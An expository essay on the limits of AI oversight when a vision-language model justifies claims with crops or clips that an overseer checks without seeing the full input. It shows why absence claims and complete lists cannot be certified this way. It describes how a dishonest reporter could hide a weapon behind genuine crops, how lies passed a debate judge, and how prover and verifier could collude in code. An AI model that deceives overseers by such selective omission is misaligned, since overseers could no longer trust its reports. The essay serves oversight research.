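# What pointers into an image or recording cannot show: omissions and absences

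## What a pointer tells an overseer who cannot see the input

Vision-language models take images or video together with text and answer in text, and related models do the same for sound. People who rely on the answers often want to know which part of the picture or recording an answer comes from, so that they can check it themselves. A *pointer* is a reference to a part of the input (a box drawn on an image, a crop, a span of seconds in a recording) that the model offers as evidence for a claim and that is small enough for a person to check. Pointers work well for some claims and not at all for others, and the difference matters most when the person checking has no access to the rest of the input.

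For example, a model, the *reporter*, might receive a photograph of a crowded hall, 8,000 pixels wide and 6,000 high, and return two lines. The first reads "one red suitcase, here" with a box marking its location, and the second reads "no weapon present" without one. An *overseer*, who may be a person or another model, has to accept or reject each line without seeing the photograph.

### Checking the suitcase

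The overseer begins by receiving the crop inside the box. Say it measures 480 by 400 pixels, which is 0.4% of the photograph.

The overseer first needs to know that the crop comes from this photograph, since a reporter could send a crop of a suitcase from another image. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two models argue in front of a judge who cannot examine everything they can, and they stated that this works only if the material the models reveal cannot be a lie. Otherwise, they observe, it is like debating whether a coin came up heads when nobody uncovers the coin.

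Cryptography can meet the condition. In *JPEGs Just Got Snipped*, Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues (2025) designed a signature that can still be checked after an image is cropped. The camera divides the image into blocks and signs each block together with its row and column, using a fresh key made for that image. It then signs the fresh public key and the width and height of the whole image with its long-term key. Anyone can cut out a rectangle of blocks and combine their signatures into one short signature without a secret key, and the recipient can check the result. In JPEG's 8-by-8-pixel blocks, the hall photograph measures 1,000 by 750 blocks and the suitcase crop 60 by 50. If the check succeeds, the overseer knows that these 3,000 blocks sit at the stated place in an image of 750,000 blocks. A crop patched together from two photographs would fail because their keys differ. But the overseer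 must know in advance which fresh key belongs to the hall photograph, or a crop of another picture from the same camera would also pass.

Many images have no signature. *Can an Agent Trust Its Own Zoom?* (2026) deals with microscope slides and compares the images themselves. The verifier has an overview of a region at 2 micrometres per pixel and receives a close-up at 0.5. It estimates from the two images where the close-up belongs, compares that estimate with the box named in the claim, and abstains if the match is unreliable. The threshold is set so that the verifier accepts at most 1% of the incorrect claims in a calibration set. To use this method for the hall, an overseer would need at least a coarse copy of the photograph, which only some overseers have.

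What remains is to look at the crop and see whether it shows a red suitcase. This is less trivial than it sounds, because a model's answer and its own evidence can come apart. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *SIEVES*, worked with models that zoom in on parts of an image before they answer, and noticed that such a model would sometimes find the right region and then give an answer that did not fit the crop. To label these cases they gave a second vision-language model only the crops and the first model's closing message, and asked whether the two agreed. On 200 randomly chosen samples, human annotators gave the same label 92% of the time. That is close to the overseer's position with the suitcase, so the check seems feasible, if not perfect. (The scoring model that Rodriguez and Rohrbach went on to train also receives the full image, so its results do not carry over to an overseer who lacks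 it.)

If every check passes, the overseer can accept the claim that the suitcase is there. The overseer has not seen 99.6% of the photograph and does not need to, because nothing elsewhere in the hall could show that the suitcase is absent.

### Why an overseer may lack the input

Sometimes the overseer is a language model that cannot take images. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, had pairs of vision-language models argue about a picture before a text-only judge, which read only their descriptions and arguments. They point out that in earlier debates about long stories, the debaters could quote passages to the judge. A quotation is a pointer into a text, and their own judge had no equivalent for pictures. In *EviSafe* (2026), a safety evaluation for vision-language models, the judge is GPT-5.4, which receives the models' outputs and a reference annotation of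 the scene, but not the image. A blinded audit of 200 records found that the judge and human annotators agreed on 92.5% of decisions about the models' ordinary responses and on 84.3% of the fields that describe evidence. This is decent agreement, but the method depends on someone having looked at the picture and written the annotation, and the judge cannot tell when the annotator has left something out.

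In other cases there is too much to view. Irving and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a 10-gigapixel image of the sky supports cosmic inflation, where their models would show the judge small regions of the image. Video can also be too long to watch. Forty cameras running day and night produce 960 hours of video a day, and an overseer working eight hours can watch less than 1% of that at normal speed.

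The overseer may also be unable to see the input because it is private. A hospital may let an outside auditor check a statement about a scan without handing over the scan. Some facts about a photograph can be proved without revealing any pixels. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) demonstrates a cryptographic proof that a camera captured an image within a given distance of a public landmark, while the exact coordinates stay secret. Its proofs concern metadata and compact descriptors computed from the image, which is much less than searching the picture for weapons. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) addresses the general problem of verifying a claim while keeping the evidence hidden from the verifier, and extends an impossibility result about such hiding to debates. Pointers are a compromise, since each one reveals its own crop and leaves the rest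 hidden.

In all of these settings, the overseer can still get crops (or, for a text-only judge, their coordinates), timestamps and short clips from a recording, and the dimensions of the whole. On the prototype website that Irving and colleagues built for human players, the judge sees the debaters' rectangles on a blank background, and each debater may uncover a single pixel. The dimensions deserve more attention than they usually get, because an overseer who knows that the hall photograph has 48 million pixels, or that a recording lasts three hours, can work out how little the pointers cover. A 20-second clip covers about 0.2% of a three-hour recording.

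### Claims of presence, of absence and of a full list

An *existential claim* is a claim that the input contains at least one thing of a stated kind. An *absence claim* is a claim that the input contains nothing of that kind. An *exhaustive listing* is a list of items together with the claim that there are no others.

| | Image | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential claim | There is a red suitcase in the hall. | A van stops at the gate. | A caller reads out an account number. |
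| Absence claim | There is no weapon in the hall. | Nobody enters the storeroom overnight. | Nobody mentions a price during the call. |
| Exhaustive listing | These 12 bags are all the bags in the hall. | These four vehicles, and no others, pass the gate. | These two people are the only speakers. |

An exhaustive listing combines a claim that each item is present, which a pointer can support, with a claim that nothing else is. It is easy to make the second claim by accident. "One red suitcase, here" could mean that there is a red suitcase or that there is exactly one, and the crop supports only the first reading.

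Radiology has had to decide how to handle claims of absence because its reports contain so many. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, built a model that writes chest X-ray reports and attaches zero or more boxes to each sentence. Under their rules, "No pneumothorax" (no air between the lung and the chest wall) needs no box. Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson (2025), in *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding*, agree that negated findings should get no box. They report that 41% of cases in PadChest-GR, a dataset of annotated X-ray reports, have no box, though that figure also includes sentences about normal anatomy and the like. Most earlier systems for matching phrases to regions excluded such sentences from training and testing.

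Zhang and colleagues give an example from an older dataset, which paired the sentence "There is no pleural effusion, pneumothorax, or pulmonary edema" with six boxes around the lungs and neighbouring structures. They deleted all six, which is right if a box is supposed to mark a finding. Boxes around both lungs indicate where a pneumothorax would be if the patient had one. An overseer who received all of those crops would be reading most of the X-ray again, which a pointer was supposed to make unnecessary.

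### Precision, recall and who can compute them

Suppose the reporter also sends boxes for the bags in the hall. It sends nine correct boxes, but the hall contains twelve bags. *Precision* is the share of reported items that are in the input, here 9 out of 9, or 100%. *Recall* is the share of items in the input that the reporter found, here 9 out of 12, or 75%. The remaining 25% is the *miss rate*. The three missing bags are *omissions*, relevant things that are in the input but not in the report. If the reporter had also drawn a box around a shadow and called it a bag, that would have been a *fabrication*, something in the report that is not in the input (the literature mostly calls it a hallucination). Precision would have dropped to 90%, and recall would not have changed.

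The overseer can calculate precision by checking the nine crops, because its denominator is the number of boxes in the report. Recall is measured against all twelve bags in the photograph. The overseer doesn't have the photograph and can't infer that total from the crops, since nine correct crops would look the same whether the hall held nine bags or forty.

Researchers can report both precision and recall because they test on material that somebody has already examined. Bannur and colleagues compare each generated X-ray report with one that a radiologist wrote. Their precision is the share of generated sentences that follow from the radiologist's report, and their recall is the share of the radiologist's sentences that follow from the generated one. On PadChest-GR they measured 56% precision and 51% recall, so the model failed to convey about half of what the radiologists reported. This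 recall is measured against the radiologist's report rather than the X-ray, so a nodule that both the model and the radiologist overlook does not lower it. If only the model finds the nodule, reporting it counts against precision.

*video-SALMONN 2* (2025) applies the same idea to captions for video with sound. Its benchmark lists the events in each clip, and a language model counts the events that a caption omits, gets wrong or invents. The missing rate is the number of omitted events divided by the number on the list. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong or invented events divided by the same number, so it is not quite one minus precision. The reporter with ten boxes and one shadow would have a hallucination rate of 1 in 12, though 1 in 10 of its boxes is false. Both rates require the list. SIEVES needed one too, because its training labels for whether a model looked in the right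 place measure how much of the annotated regions the crops cover. An overseer with a new photograph has no list and would have to do the reporter's job to make one.

### Soundness and two senses of completeness

The theory of interactive proofs has a vocabulary for the position of somebody who must judge a claim with help from a party they don't trust. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the standard definitions in a paper on AI safety. A prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that an input *x* belongs to a set *L*; for the suitcase, *L* would be the set of all photographs with a red suitcase in them. The protocol has to satisfy two conditions:

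- *Completeness*: if *x* is in *L*, there is an honest way for the prover to behave that makes the verifier accept with probability 1.
- *Soundness*: if *x* is not in *L*, then no prover, however it behaves, gets the verifier to accept with probability greater than some small δ.

An honest reporter can get every true claim accepted, and a false claim has only a small chance of passing the check. A pointer is about the simplest protocol of this kind, with a single message from prover to verifier.

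*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) applies both conditions to pieces of images. The verifier, Arthur, sees only a fragment and has to name the class of the whole picture or answer that he doesn't know. One prover, Merlin, picks fragments that help him, and another, Morgana, picks fragments that mislead him. Arthur isn't told which of them picked the fragment. Completeness is the rate at which Arthur is right with Merlin's fragments, and soundness is the rate at which Morgana fails to fool him. Both can be measured on a test set. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could settle on a private code in which a patch of sea means "boat" and a patch of sky means "island", even though both kinds of picture contain sea and sky. The fragments would be genuine and the answers correct, but the fragments would not be evidence for the answers.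 Wäldchen and colleagues add that for many problems, including their own small test cases, no strategy is both perfectly complete and perfectly sound when the size of the fragment is limited.

Real verifiers also make more ordinary mistakes. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which puts language models in both roles, notes that a verifier near the edge of its competence may reject good arguments, which breaks completeness, or accept flawed ones, which breaks soundness. In the hall example, an overseer might reject a real suitcase because the crop is dark, or accept a red crate as one.

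With a competent overseer and authentic crops, though, the suitcase claim does well on both counts. The word "completeness" can apply to a report or to a protocol. A report is complete if it leaves out nothing relevant, while a protocol is complete if an honest reporter can get every true claim accepted. Neither kind of completeness holds in the hall.

The report may leave things out even when every pointer in it is correct, as it did with three of the twelve bags. An honest reporter also has no pointer that would convince the overseer of a true claim such as "no weapon present", because a reporter hiding a pistol could send the same genuine crop of bare floor. The overseer can accept absence claims on trust, which loses soundness because false claims pass as easily as true ones, or reject them all for lack of evidence, including the true ones.

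There are five main proposals for giving an overseer some warrant for absence claims and full lists:

- Developers train the reporter to list everything relevant and to report absences correctly.
- A system cuts the input into *tiles* and examines every one of them.
- A second model searches the same input independently, and the overseer compares what the two found.
- Testers run the reporter on calibration cases whose contents they know, and derive a statistical bound on its miss rate for new cases.
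- An *opponent*, a second model with access to the input, earns a reward for showing that the reporter's claim is false, for instance by pointing to the weapon.

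## Why correct pointers cannot establish an absence

Even a reporter that has searched the whole hall and found no weapon cannot send a short proof that there is none. This follows from a simple argument in the study of decision trees, a part of computer science concerned with how much of an input someone must read to be sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question.

### One tile against eighty

Dividing the photograph into 10 columns and 8 rows gives *n* = 80 tiles of 800 by 750 pixels. Let x_i = 1 if tile *i* shows a weapon and x_i = 0 if it doesn't. For simplicity, we assume that any weapon in the hall would be recognisable in at least one tile. The claim "a weapon is present" is then the OR of the 80 values, which is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

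If an image is divided into 80 tiles and tile 57 shows a pistol, a crop of that tile proves that the image contains a pistol, whatever the other 79 tiles show.

Now suppose the hall contains no weapon, and the reporter sends genuine crops of 79 of the 80 tiles, showing floor, coats and luggage, but leaves out tile 57. The same 79 crops could come from a photograph that is identical except for a pistol in tile 57. An overseer who accepts "no weapon present" on this evidence would therefore also accept it when it is false. This is true whichever tile the reporter leaves out, so the overseer needs all 80. Signing the crops doesn't help, because a signature shows that the 79 tiles are genuine, and they are genuine in both photographs.

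*Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity* (Buhrman and de Wolf, 2000) gives the standard definitions. A *certificate* for a yes-or-no function *f* is a choice of some of the input's variables, with a value for each, such that every input with those values has the same answer. Its size is the number of variables chosen. The *certificate complexity* of *f* on an input *x* is the size of the smallest certificate that agrees with *x*, and the certificate complexity of *f* is the maximum over all inputs. For the OR of *n* variables, a "yes" always has a certificate of size 1, while a certificate for a "no" needs all *n* variables.

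A pointer is a certificate in this sense. Arora and Barak (2006) note in *Decision Trees* that every certificate for "no" must share a variable with every certificate for "yes" and give it a different value. Otherwise a single input could agree with both, and its answer would be both yes and no. A proof of absence therefore has to rule out every pointer that could have shown the thing to be present. In the hall, any one of the 80 tiles could prove that a weapon is there, so a proof that there is none has to include all 80.

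Choosing each tile in light of the earlier ones doesn't help. Arora and Barak imagine an adversary who answers 0 to each of the first *n* − 1 questions, whatever their order, so the result stays open until the last. They also roughly compare functions that have short certificates for "yes" to NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a proof that is quick to check, and functions that have short certificates for "no" to coNP, in which every "no" has such a proof. The claim that a weapon is present belongs on the NP side. Its denial is hard to prove but easy to refute, since one tile with a pistol is enough, and this is why an opponent might be useful.

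### Choosing the tiles at random

Even if an overseer rarely needs proof, whether 79 harmless tiles out of 80 count as evidence of an absence depends on who chose the 79.

Suppose the reporter chose the tiles, and that it would hide a pistol if there were one. It can find 79 harmless tiles whether the hall is empty or has a pistol in one tile. The overseer would receive 79 harmless tiles in either case, so by Bayes' rule they should not change its estimate of the chance of a pistol. If that estimate was 10% at the start, it should still be 10%.

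Suppose instead that the overseer picks *k* different tiles at random and the reporter has to supply them. If a weapon is visible in just one tile, the chance that the overseer finds it is *k*/80. Eight tiles give a 10% chance and 40 give 50%. A 95% chance requires 76 tiles, which is nearly the whole photograph. Harmless tiles now count as evidence that there is no weapon, but 40 of them only lower the 10% suspicion to about 5%.

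A cleverer random procedure can't do much better. Suppose a procedure never raises a false alarm, and let q_j be the probability that it reads tile *j* at some point when run on the empty hall. If a pistol is placed in tile *j*, the procedure behaves exactly as before unless it reads that tile, so it finds the pistol with probability at most q_j. For the procedure to have a 95% chance of finding a pistol whichever tile it is in, each of the 80 values q_j must be at least 0.95. The sum of these values is the expected number of tiles the procedure reads in an empty hall, which is therefore at least 76.

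Buhrman and de Wolf include a theorem of this type by Noam Nisan for procedures that may be wrong in either direction up to a third of the time. Even these procedures must examine at least *n*/3 tiles, which is 27 in the hall. The chance of finding a weapon rises when many tiles show one, and sampling formulas for batches of goods use this fact, but a single pistol is enough to make the claim false.

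### Lists and counts

The same argument applies to the nine boxes around bags. Let x_i = 1 now mean that tile *i* shows a bag, and assume that each tile shows at most one bag and no bag crosses a border.

Nine correct crops prove that the hall contains at least nine bags, provided that no two show parts of the same bag. To prove that it contains at most nine, the reporter would have to show 71 tiles without a bag. Proving that it contains exactly nine requires showing all 80 tiles.

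Proving the answer to other questions about the number of bags can take just as many tiles. Buhrman and de Wolf call a function *symmetric* if its value depends only on how many of the variables equal 1. They show that every symmetric function that isn't constant has an input where at least (*n* + 1)/2 of the variables would each flip the answer if changed alone. A certificate for that input has to include all of those variables. So for any such question about the number of bags (whether it is even, or more than 30), some possible photograph requires at least 41 of the 80 tiles to prove the answer. Even for "at least nine", if the hall held only eight bags, proving that the answer is no would require 72 tiles without a bag.

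The same is true of recordings. A three-hour call can be split into 540 clips of 20 seconds each. Two of those clips can prove that at least two people speak, but a third person might speak in any of the others.

### Absences that do have short proofs

Everyday claims of absence are often easy to prove. The argument above assumes that any unread tile could have shown a weapon without any change in the tiles the overseer saw. When that assumption fails, a proof can be much shorter.

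A crop or clip can prove an absence if it covers the whole area and period that need checking. One crop proves "This seat is empty" if it shows the whole seat, and a 20-second clip can prove that nobody spoke during those 20 seconds. Sometimes the claim narrows the search in space but not in time. To check whether anybody entered a storeroom overnight through its only door, an overseer needs just the part of the picture with the door in it, but needs it for the whole night. The chest X-rays mentioned earlier are an awkward case because the region to check is known but takes up much of the image.

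**The thing would be large.** Suppose that any van parked in the hall would completely fill some two-by-two square of tiles. The overseer can then rule out a van by checking every second tile in every second row, 20 in all, because every two-by-two square includes one of them. At least 20 tiles are necessary, since the grid divides into 20 separate squares and a van could fill any square with no checked tile. Buhrman and de Wolf prove the general rule that a certificate must include at least one variable from each of the separate groups that could change the answer. These groups have four tiles each for a van and one for a pistol. Similarly, about 18 short, evenly spaced clips are enough to rule out an alarm that would ring for at least ten minutes in a three-hour recording.

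A judge who sees only correct pointers can accept a false claim even when something visible in the image rules it out. This happened in an experiment by Irving and colleagues with MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, white on black. Two models argued about which digit an image showed, and each could reveal only white pixels to the judge. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this is likely a result of the white-pixel rule, because without it an honest player could prove that a digit is not an 8 by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

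An 8 has roughly the strokes of a 5 and some more, so the white pixels of a 5 tend to fit an 8 as well. A missing stroke distinguishes the 5, and the rules gave the honest player no way to point to it. In certificate terms, "this is an 8" is an AND of many conditions, so one failed condition refutes it. But using a black pixel to show that a condition failed depends on knowing the different ways people write 8s, because the pixel proves nothing if some 8s are black there too.

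With the right knowledge, one pointer can cover a long stretch of a recording. If the scoreboard shows 0–0 in the last second of a football match, the overseer can conclude that nobody scored in the preceding 90 minutes, because any goal would have changed the score. This assumes that the scoreboard is correct and that the referee allowed every goal.

**The data are in order.** The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory, which turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Its security extensions let the owner of a part of the directory, called a *zone*, sign the entries so that nobody can forge them. But a name that doesn't exist has no entry to sign, and the owner can't sign a denial in advance for every possible name. *Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS* (Gieben and Mekking, 2014) explains that one all-purpose "no such name" message won't work either,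 because an attacker could save a copy and send it in reply to a query for a name that does exist.

The standard solves this by sorting the names. *Resource Records for the DNS Security Extensions* (Arends, 2005) specifies a record for each name that gives the next existing name, and the owner signs these records too. In Gieben and Mekking's example, a zone contains the names example.org, a.example.org and d.example.org. If someone asks for b.example.org, the server returns the signed record showing that "d" follows "a". Since "b" would come between them, it doesn't exist. The last record in the zone points back to the first, so there is no gap at the end.

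The proof takes at most two such records, however many names the zone has. The second may be needed to show that the zone has no wildcard, an entry that answers for names without their own. Adding "b" would have changed the evidence, because the record for "a" would then have listed "b" as its successor. The proof therefore also requires that someone the client trusts had the complete list and put it in order. A newer standard, *Compact Denial of Existence in DNSSEC* (Huque, Elmerot and Gudmundsson, 2025), makes that reliance on trust more explicit. It describes servers that sign a denial on demand for the one name in the query. The client has the key holder's word about that name, and the record no longer reveals two real neighbours, which stops outsiders from collecting the whole list one neighbour at a time.

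A photograph's tiles are ordered by position rather than content, so two neighbouring tiles don't show what is in a third. Somebody could examine the hall, write an alphabetical index of everything in it, and sign each pair of neighbouring entries. A signed record that "window" comes directly after "umbrella" would prove that "weapon" is not in the index. It would not prove that the index is complete, which is what the overseer wanted to know.

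### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

A crop of a suitcase is good evidence because a person can see the suitcase in it. When the verifier is a trained classifier, it is less obvious that the fragment supports the answer. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a theorem about when it does. As before, Arthur classifies an image from a fragment that comes from either Merlin, who helps him, or Morgana, who misleads him.

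The theorem covers images that belong to one of two classes. It has two conditions, each of which must hold in both classes:

- *Completeness*: with Merlin's fragment, Arthur names the right class with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- *Soundness*: with Morgana's fragment, Arthur names the wrong class with probability at most ε_s. An answer of "don't know" is not an error here.

The theorem then gives a lower bound on the *average precision* of Merlin's fragments. To compute this precision, pick an image at random and take the fragment that Merlin would send. Collect all images that contain the same fragment, and note what share of them belong to the class of the original. The average of these shares is the precision. (This is a different quantity from the precision of the list of bags.) If it is 100%, the fragment settles the class. If it is 50% and the classes are the same size, the fragment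 is useless. The bound is

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − [(κ/α) · ε_s] / [1 − ε_c + (κ/α) · ε_s / B]

where the remaining symbols describe the data and the players:

- *B* is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller, so it equals 1 when they are equal.
- α compares Morgana with Merlin. Some of the fragments with which Merlin convinces Arthur also occur in images of the other class. α is Morgana's success rate on those images divided by Merlin's success rate on images of his own class that contain such fragments, taken for whichever class gives the lower ratio. It equals 1 if she exploits the fragments as reliably as he uses them.
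- κ, the *asymmetric feature correlation*, measures how far a set of fragments can be crowded into a few images of one class while being spread over many images of the other.

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate κ with pictures of fruit and fish. One class has six pictures with a single fruit each, and one picture with all six fish. The other has six pictures with a single fish each, and one picture with all six fruits. Every fruit and every fish appears once in each class, so none of them is evidence for either class, and the precision is 50%. But Merlin can still send a fruit for one class and a fish for the other, and Arthur will be right in six cases out of seven. Morgana can fool Arthur only in the two pictures with six objects. Both error rates are only 1/7, but κ is 6, so the lower bound on precision is about 36%, which is below the true 50%.

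The effect of κ is generally large. With error rates of 5% and κ, α and *B* all equal to 1, the precision is at least 90%. If κ is 6, the guaranteed minimum drops to 71%.

Anyone with a test set can measure the two error rates and *B*, but κ and α are harder to measure. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that both stay within constant limits and say that they can't currently confirm this for a given dataset. They prove that κ is at most the number of different fragments that an image can contain, but for rectangular crops of a fixed size that number grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and the hall photograph has 48 million. In their tests on pairs of MNIST digits, the bound was always below the estimated precision. One of Merlin's fragments of a 4, for instance, also occurred in other images, 13 in total, all of them 4s. These results are encouraging, but the images are tiny. Turan,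 Asadulla and colleagues extend the method to larger images in *Neural Concept Verifier* (2026). They state that κ and α can't in general be estimated from data, and they use the theorem as motivation without measuring the bound in their experiments.

Morgana does catch private codes of the kind mentioned earlier. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a system on census records to accept only men. Merlin could send one attribute of each person and was penalised for sending "sex". When they ignored soundness, Merlin signalled sex in code, sending education for men and working hours for women. When they required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to sending "sex" despite the penalty. With a higher penalty he stopped, but accuracy fell to 45%, about the level of chance.

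But all of this concerns the fragments that Merlin selects. Precision averages over every image that contains the fragment, whatever the rest of the image shows. A fragment showing a red suitcase can therefore have 100% precision for the class "contains a suitcase" even when the hall around it is full of things nobody has mentioned.

The guarantee also fails for absence claims. Suppose Arthur has to tell photographs with a weapon from photographs without one. Merlin can send the weapon when there is one, but otherwise he has to send something harmless, such as bare floor, which Morgana can also find in almost any photograph that has a weapon. If Arthur accepts bare floor as evidence of "no weapon", Morgana fools him nearly every time, so ε_s is close to 1 and the bound is only about 50%, even with κ, α and *B* equal to 1. If he answers "don't know" to bare floor, he never recognises a photograph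 without a weapon, so ε_c is 1 and the bound is zero or lower.

The numbers could still be good if the test photographs contained a shortcut. Suppose that none of the photographs with balloons in them has a weapon. Merlin can send a balloon as evidence of "no weapon", and Morgana has no balloons to send from the photographs with weapons, so the precision is high. The theorem holds because it is about the distribution that the photographs come from, but it isn't useful for photographs outside that distribution, such as one with both a balloon and a weapon. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that informative features can reflect spurious correlations in the data.

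Turan and colleagues replace pixels with concepts. A separate model, the extractor, turns the image into a list of numbers, one for each concept, and Merlin and Morgana choose which of them Arthur sees. If "weapon" were on the list with a value of zero, Merlin could in principle point to that zero. In their set-up, however, unselected concepts also reach Arthur as zeros, so he can't tell an absent concept from one that Merlin left out. Marking the selected concepts would let him tell them apart, but he would then be relying on the extractor, which processed the whole photograph and may have missed the pistol.

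## The case for training models to report absences and list everything

An overseer who can't get proof of an absence may still have good reason to believe a reporter that has examined the whole photograph. The reporter has all 80 tiles and can judge "no weapon present" by looking, much as it judges "red suitcase present". Someone who looks into an empty room can see that nobody is there, even though they couldn't prove it to a friend on the phone.

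Models learn perceptual judgements from examples. On this view, developers should collect photographs with and without weapons, train the reporter to tell them apart, and count its mistakes on new photographs. If it makes few, the overseer should believe its reports. Similarly, people trust a silent smoke alarm because alarms of that make have a good record, even though silence doesn't prove that there is no fire.

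Bayes' rule shows how much such a record is worth. Let π be the overseer's estimate of the chance of a weapon before the report, *m* the reporter's miss rate (how often it answers "none" when there is a weapon), and *r* the rate at which it answers "none" when there isn't one. Then

P(weapon | "none") = πm / [πm + (1 − π)r]

If π is 10%, *m* is 5% and *r* is 98%, the answer "none" lowers the chance of a weapon to about 0.6%. Looking at 40 randomly chosen tiles lowered it only to about 5%.

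The miss rate matters much more than *r*. If *r* fell by half, to 49%, the chance of a weapon after "none" would be 1.1%, but if the miss rate rose to 50%, that chance would be 5.4%. An overseer therefore needs to know the miss rate, but some of the best-known tests of vision-language models don't measure it.

### What CHAIR, POPE and NOPE measure

The oldest of these tests looks for invented objects. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which dates from 2018, compares the objects that a caption mentions with a list of the objects in the picture, usually drawn from 80 categories. It has two versions, and lower scores are better:

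- CHAIR_I is the number of invented objects divided by the number of objects mentioned.
- CHAIR_S is the number of captions with at least one invented object divided by the number of captions.

CHAIR_I is one minus precision. Neither formula includes the number of objects in the picture, so omissions have no effect on the score.

Suppose the hall contains 40 objects from the list. A reporter mentions 20 objects, two of them invented, so its CHAIR_I is 10% and it omits 22 of the 40. After further training, it mentions only five objects, all real. Its CHAIR_I improves to a perfect 0%, but it now omits 35 objects.

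*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) asked five models for short captions. InstructBLIP did best, with an invented object in only 3.7% of its captions. Brevity may have helped, because its captions were also the shortest, with an average length of 8.5 against 11.6 to 64.3 for the others. When the prompt asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", MiniGPT-4's captions became almost five times as long, and the share with an invented object rose from 9.5% to 31.5%. The models are old, but the scoring formula rewards brevity in new ones too.

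Li and colleagues proposed a different test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). It consists of questions such as "Is there a car in the image?", half about objects in the image and half about objects that aren't. They chose the absent objects in three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the image. The last set is called *adversarial*, because a model that guesses from context will tend to answer "yes".

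InstructBLIP answered 88.7% of the random questions correctly and 74.4% of the adversarial ones. Three other models answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every set. Because they so rarely answered "no", their recall of over 99% means little, and their accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing.

POPE gives both *m* and *r*, so it comes closest to what the overseer needs for a single absence claim. But it tests only the objects somebody thinks to ask about, so a model could answer every question correctly and still leave most of the bags out of its own report. Li and colleagues compared the answers with captions by the same models. None of the 1,303 objects for which InstructBLIP had answered "no" appeared in its captions, and all 664 objects in its captions had received a "yes". The answers and captions are consistent, but the comparison doesn't count omissions, which would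 be objects that received a "yes" but are missing from the captions.

*Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2023) tests models on questions whose right answer is always a negative, such as "none", "nobody" or "nowhere". The questions usually assume the object is present, for instance by asking where it is or how many there are. Lovenia, Dai and colleagues found that only about 0.4% of the questions in existing datasets had such an answer, so they had ChatGPT list objects that would suit a scene but did not appear in its caption, and then turn each into a question. This produced 29,500 questions, and human reviewers judged about 92% of a sample valid. All ten models tested got less than 10% right.

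A model that always answered "none" would get full marks on those questions, so Lovenia and colleagues also included about as many ordinary ones. An overseer still can't learn the miss rate from NOPE, because the object is never there. NOPE also treats an object as absent when it isn't in the caption or labels, so the answer key can be wrong if the people who described the picture left something out.

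### Reducing omissions can increase fabrications

Si, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Two Causes, Not One*, argue that omissions and fabrications have different causes, and that methods that assume a single cause tend to reduce omissions but add fabrications.

Si and colleagues attribute many omissions to low confidence. In their example, a person in a picture is holding a spoon, but the model answers "no" when asked whether there is one. They looked at the model's *localization heads*, components whose attention reliably falls on the object that the text is about, and found that the heads' attention was on the spoon. The model had picked up the spoon's features but gave them too little weight in its answer, whereas the usual explanation would be that the spoon was too small for the model to make out.

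They attribute fabrications to false associations. Given a picture of a toilet and asked about a sink, the model answered "yes". Toilets and sinks often appear together in training data, so a model can learn to treat parts of a toilet as evidence of a sink.

One spoon doesn't show how common the first cause is, but Si and colleagues also ran a more general experiment. They artificially raised the attention to image regions that had received either much or little attention from the localization heads. Raising it in the high-attention regions made the model answer "yes" more often, and raising it in the low-attention regions made it answer "no" more often. This happened whether or not the object was there, and whether or not the original answer was correct. So the intervention changed how readily the model answered "yes" without making it better at telling presence from absence.

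They think that existing methods have the same effect. Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) compares the model's output for the real image with its output for a distorted copy, in order to reduce guesses that don't depend on the image. Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) uses a version of the image reduced to low-attention parts. If *z*(*v*) stands for the model's scores for possible next words given image *v*, SID replaces them with

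z(v) + α[z(v) − z(v_low)]

while raising attention to the high-attention parts amounts to

z(v) + β[z(v_high) − z(v)]

where α and β set the strength. Si and colleagues call these equivalent for suitable values of α and β. That would be exactly true if *z*(*v*) were a weighted average of *z*(*v*_high) and *z*(*v*_low), which nothing in a neural network guarantees, so the argument is better read as an explanation than as a proof.

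Their own method, Visual Potential Field Calibration (VPFC), relies on the observation that the high-attention parts of the image tend to lie close together when the object is present and to be scattered when it is absent. VPFC finds the centre of those parts and strengthens a square around it. If the object is there, the square mostly covers it and the model becomes more confident that it is present. If it isn't, the square takes in much low-attention background, which pushes the model towards answering "no".

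The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, on POPE. MemVR is another recent method.

| | Accuracy, random questions | Accuracy, adversarial questions | Present objects denied, adversarial | Absent objects affirmed, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1% | 83.6% | 24% | 9% |
| VCD | 88.4% | 79.3% | 21% | 21% |
| SID | 87.5% | 80.9% | 20% | 18% |
| MemVR | 88.5% | 79.2% | 20% | 21% |
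| VPFC | 89.8% | 85.8% | 22% | 6% |

The last two columns are approximations calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall), given that half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present. The same calculation for VCD on the random questions gives a slightly negative number of fabrications, so the published scores can't all be exact.

VCD reduced omissions by about three percentage points on the adversarial questions but more than doubled fabrications. Its accuracy rose on the random questions, so a developer who tested only on those would have concluded that the method worked. VPFC is the only method that improved accuracy on both sets. Most of its gain on the adversarial questions seems to come from fewer fabrications, although Si and colleagues present it mainly as a remedy for omissions. With VPFC, the model still denied the presence of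 about a fifth of the objects that were in the images.

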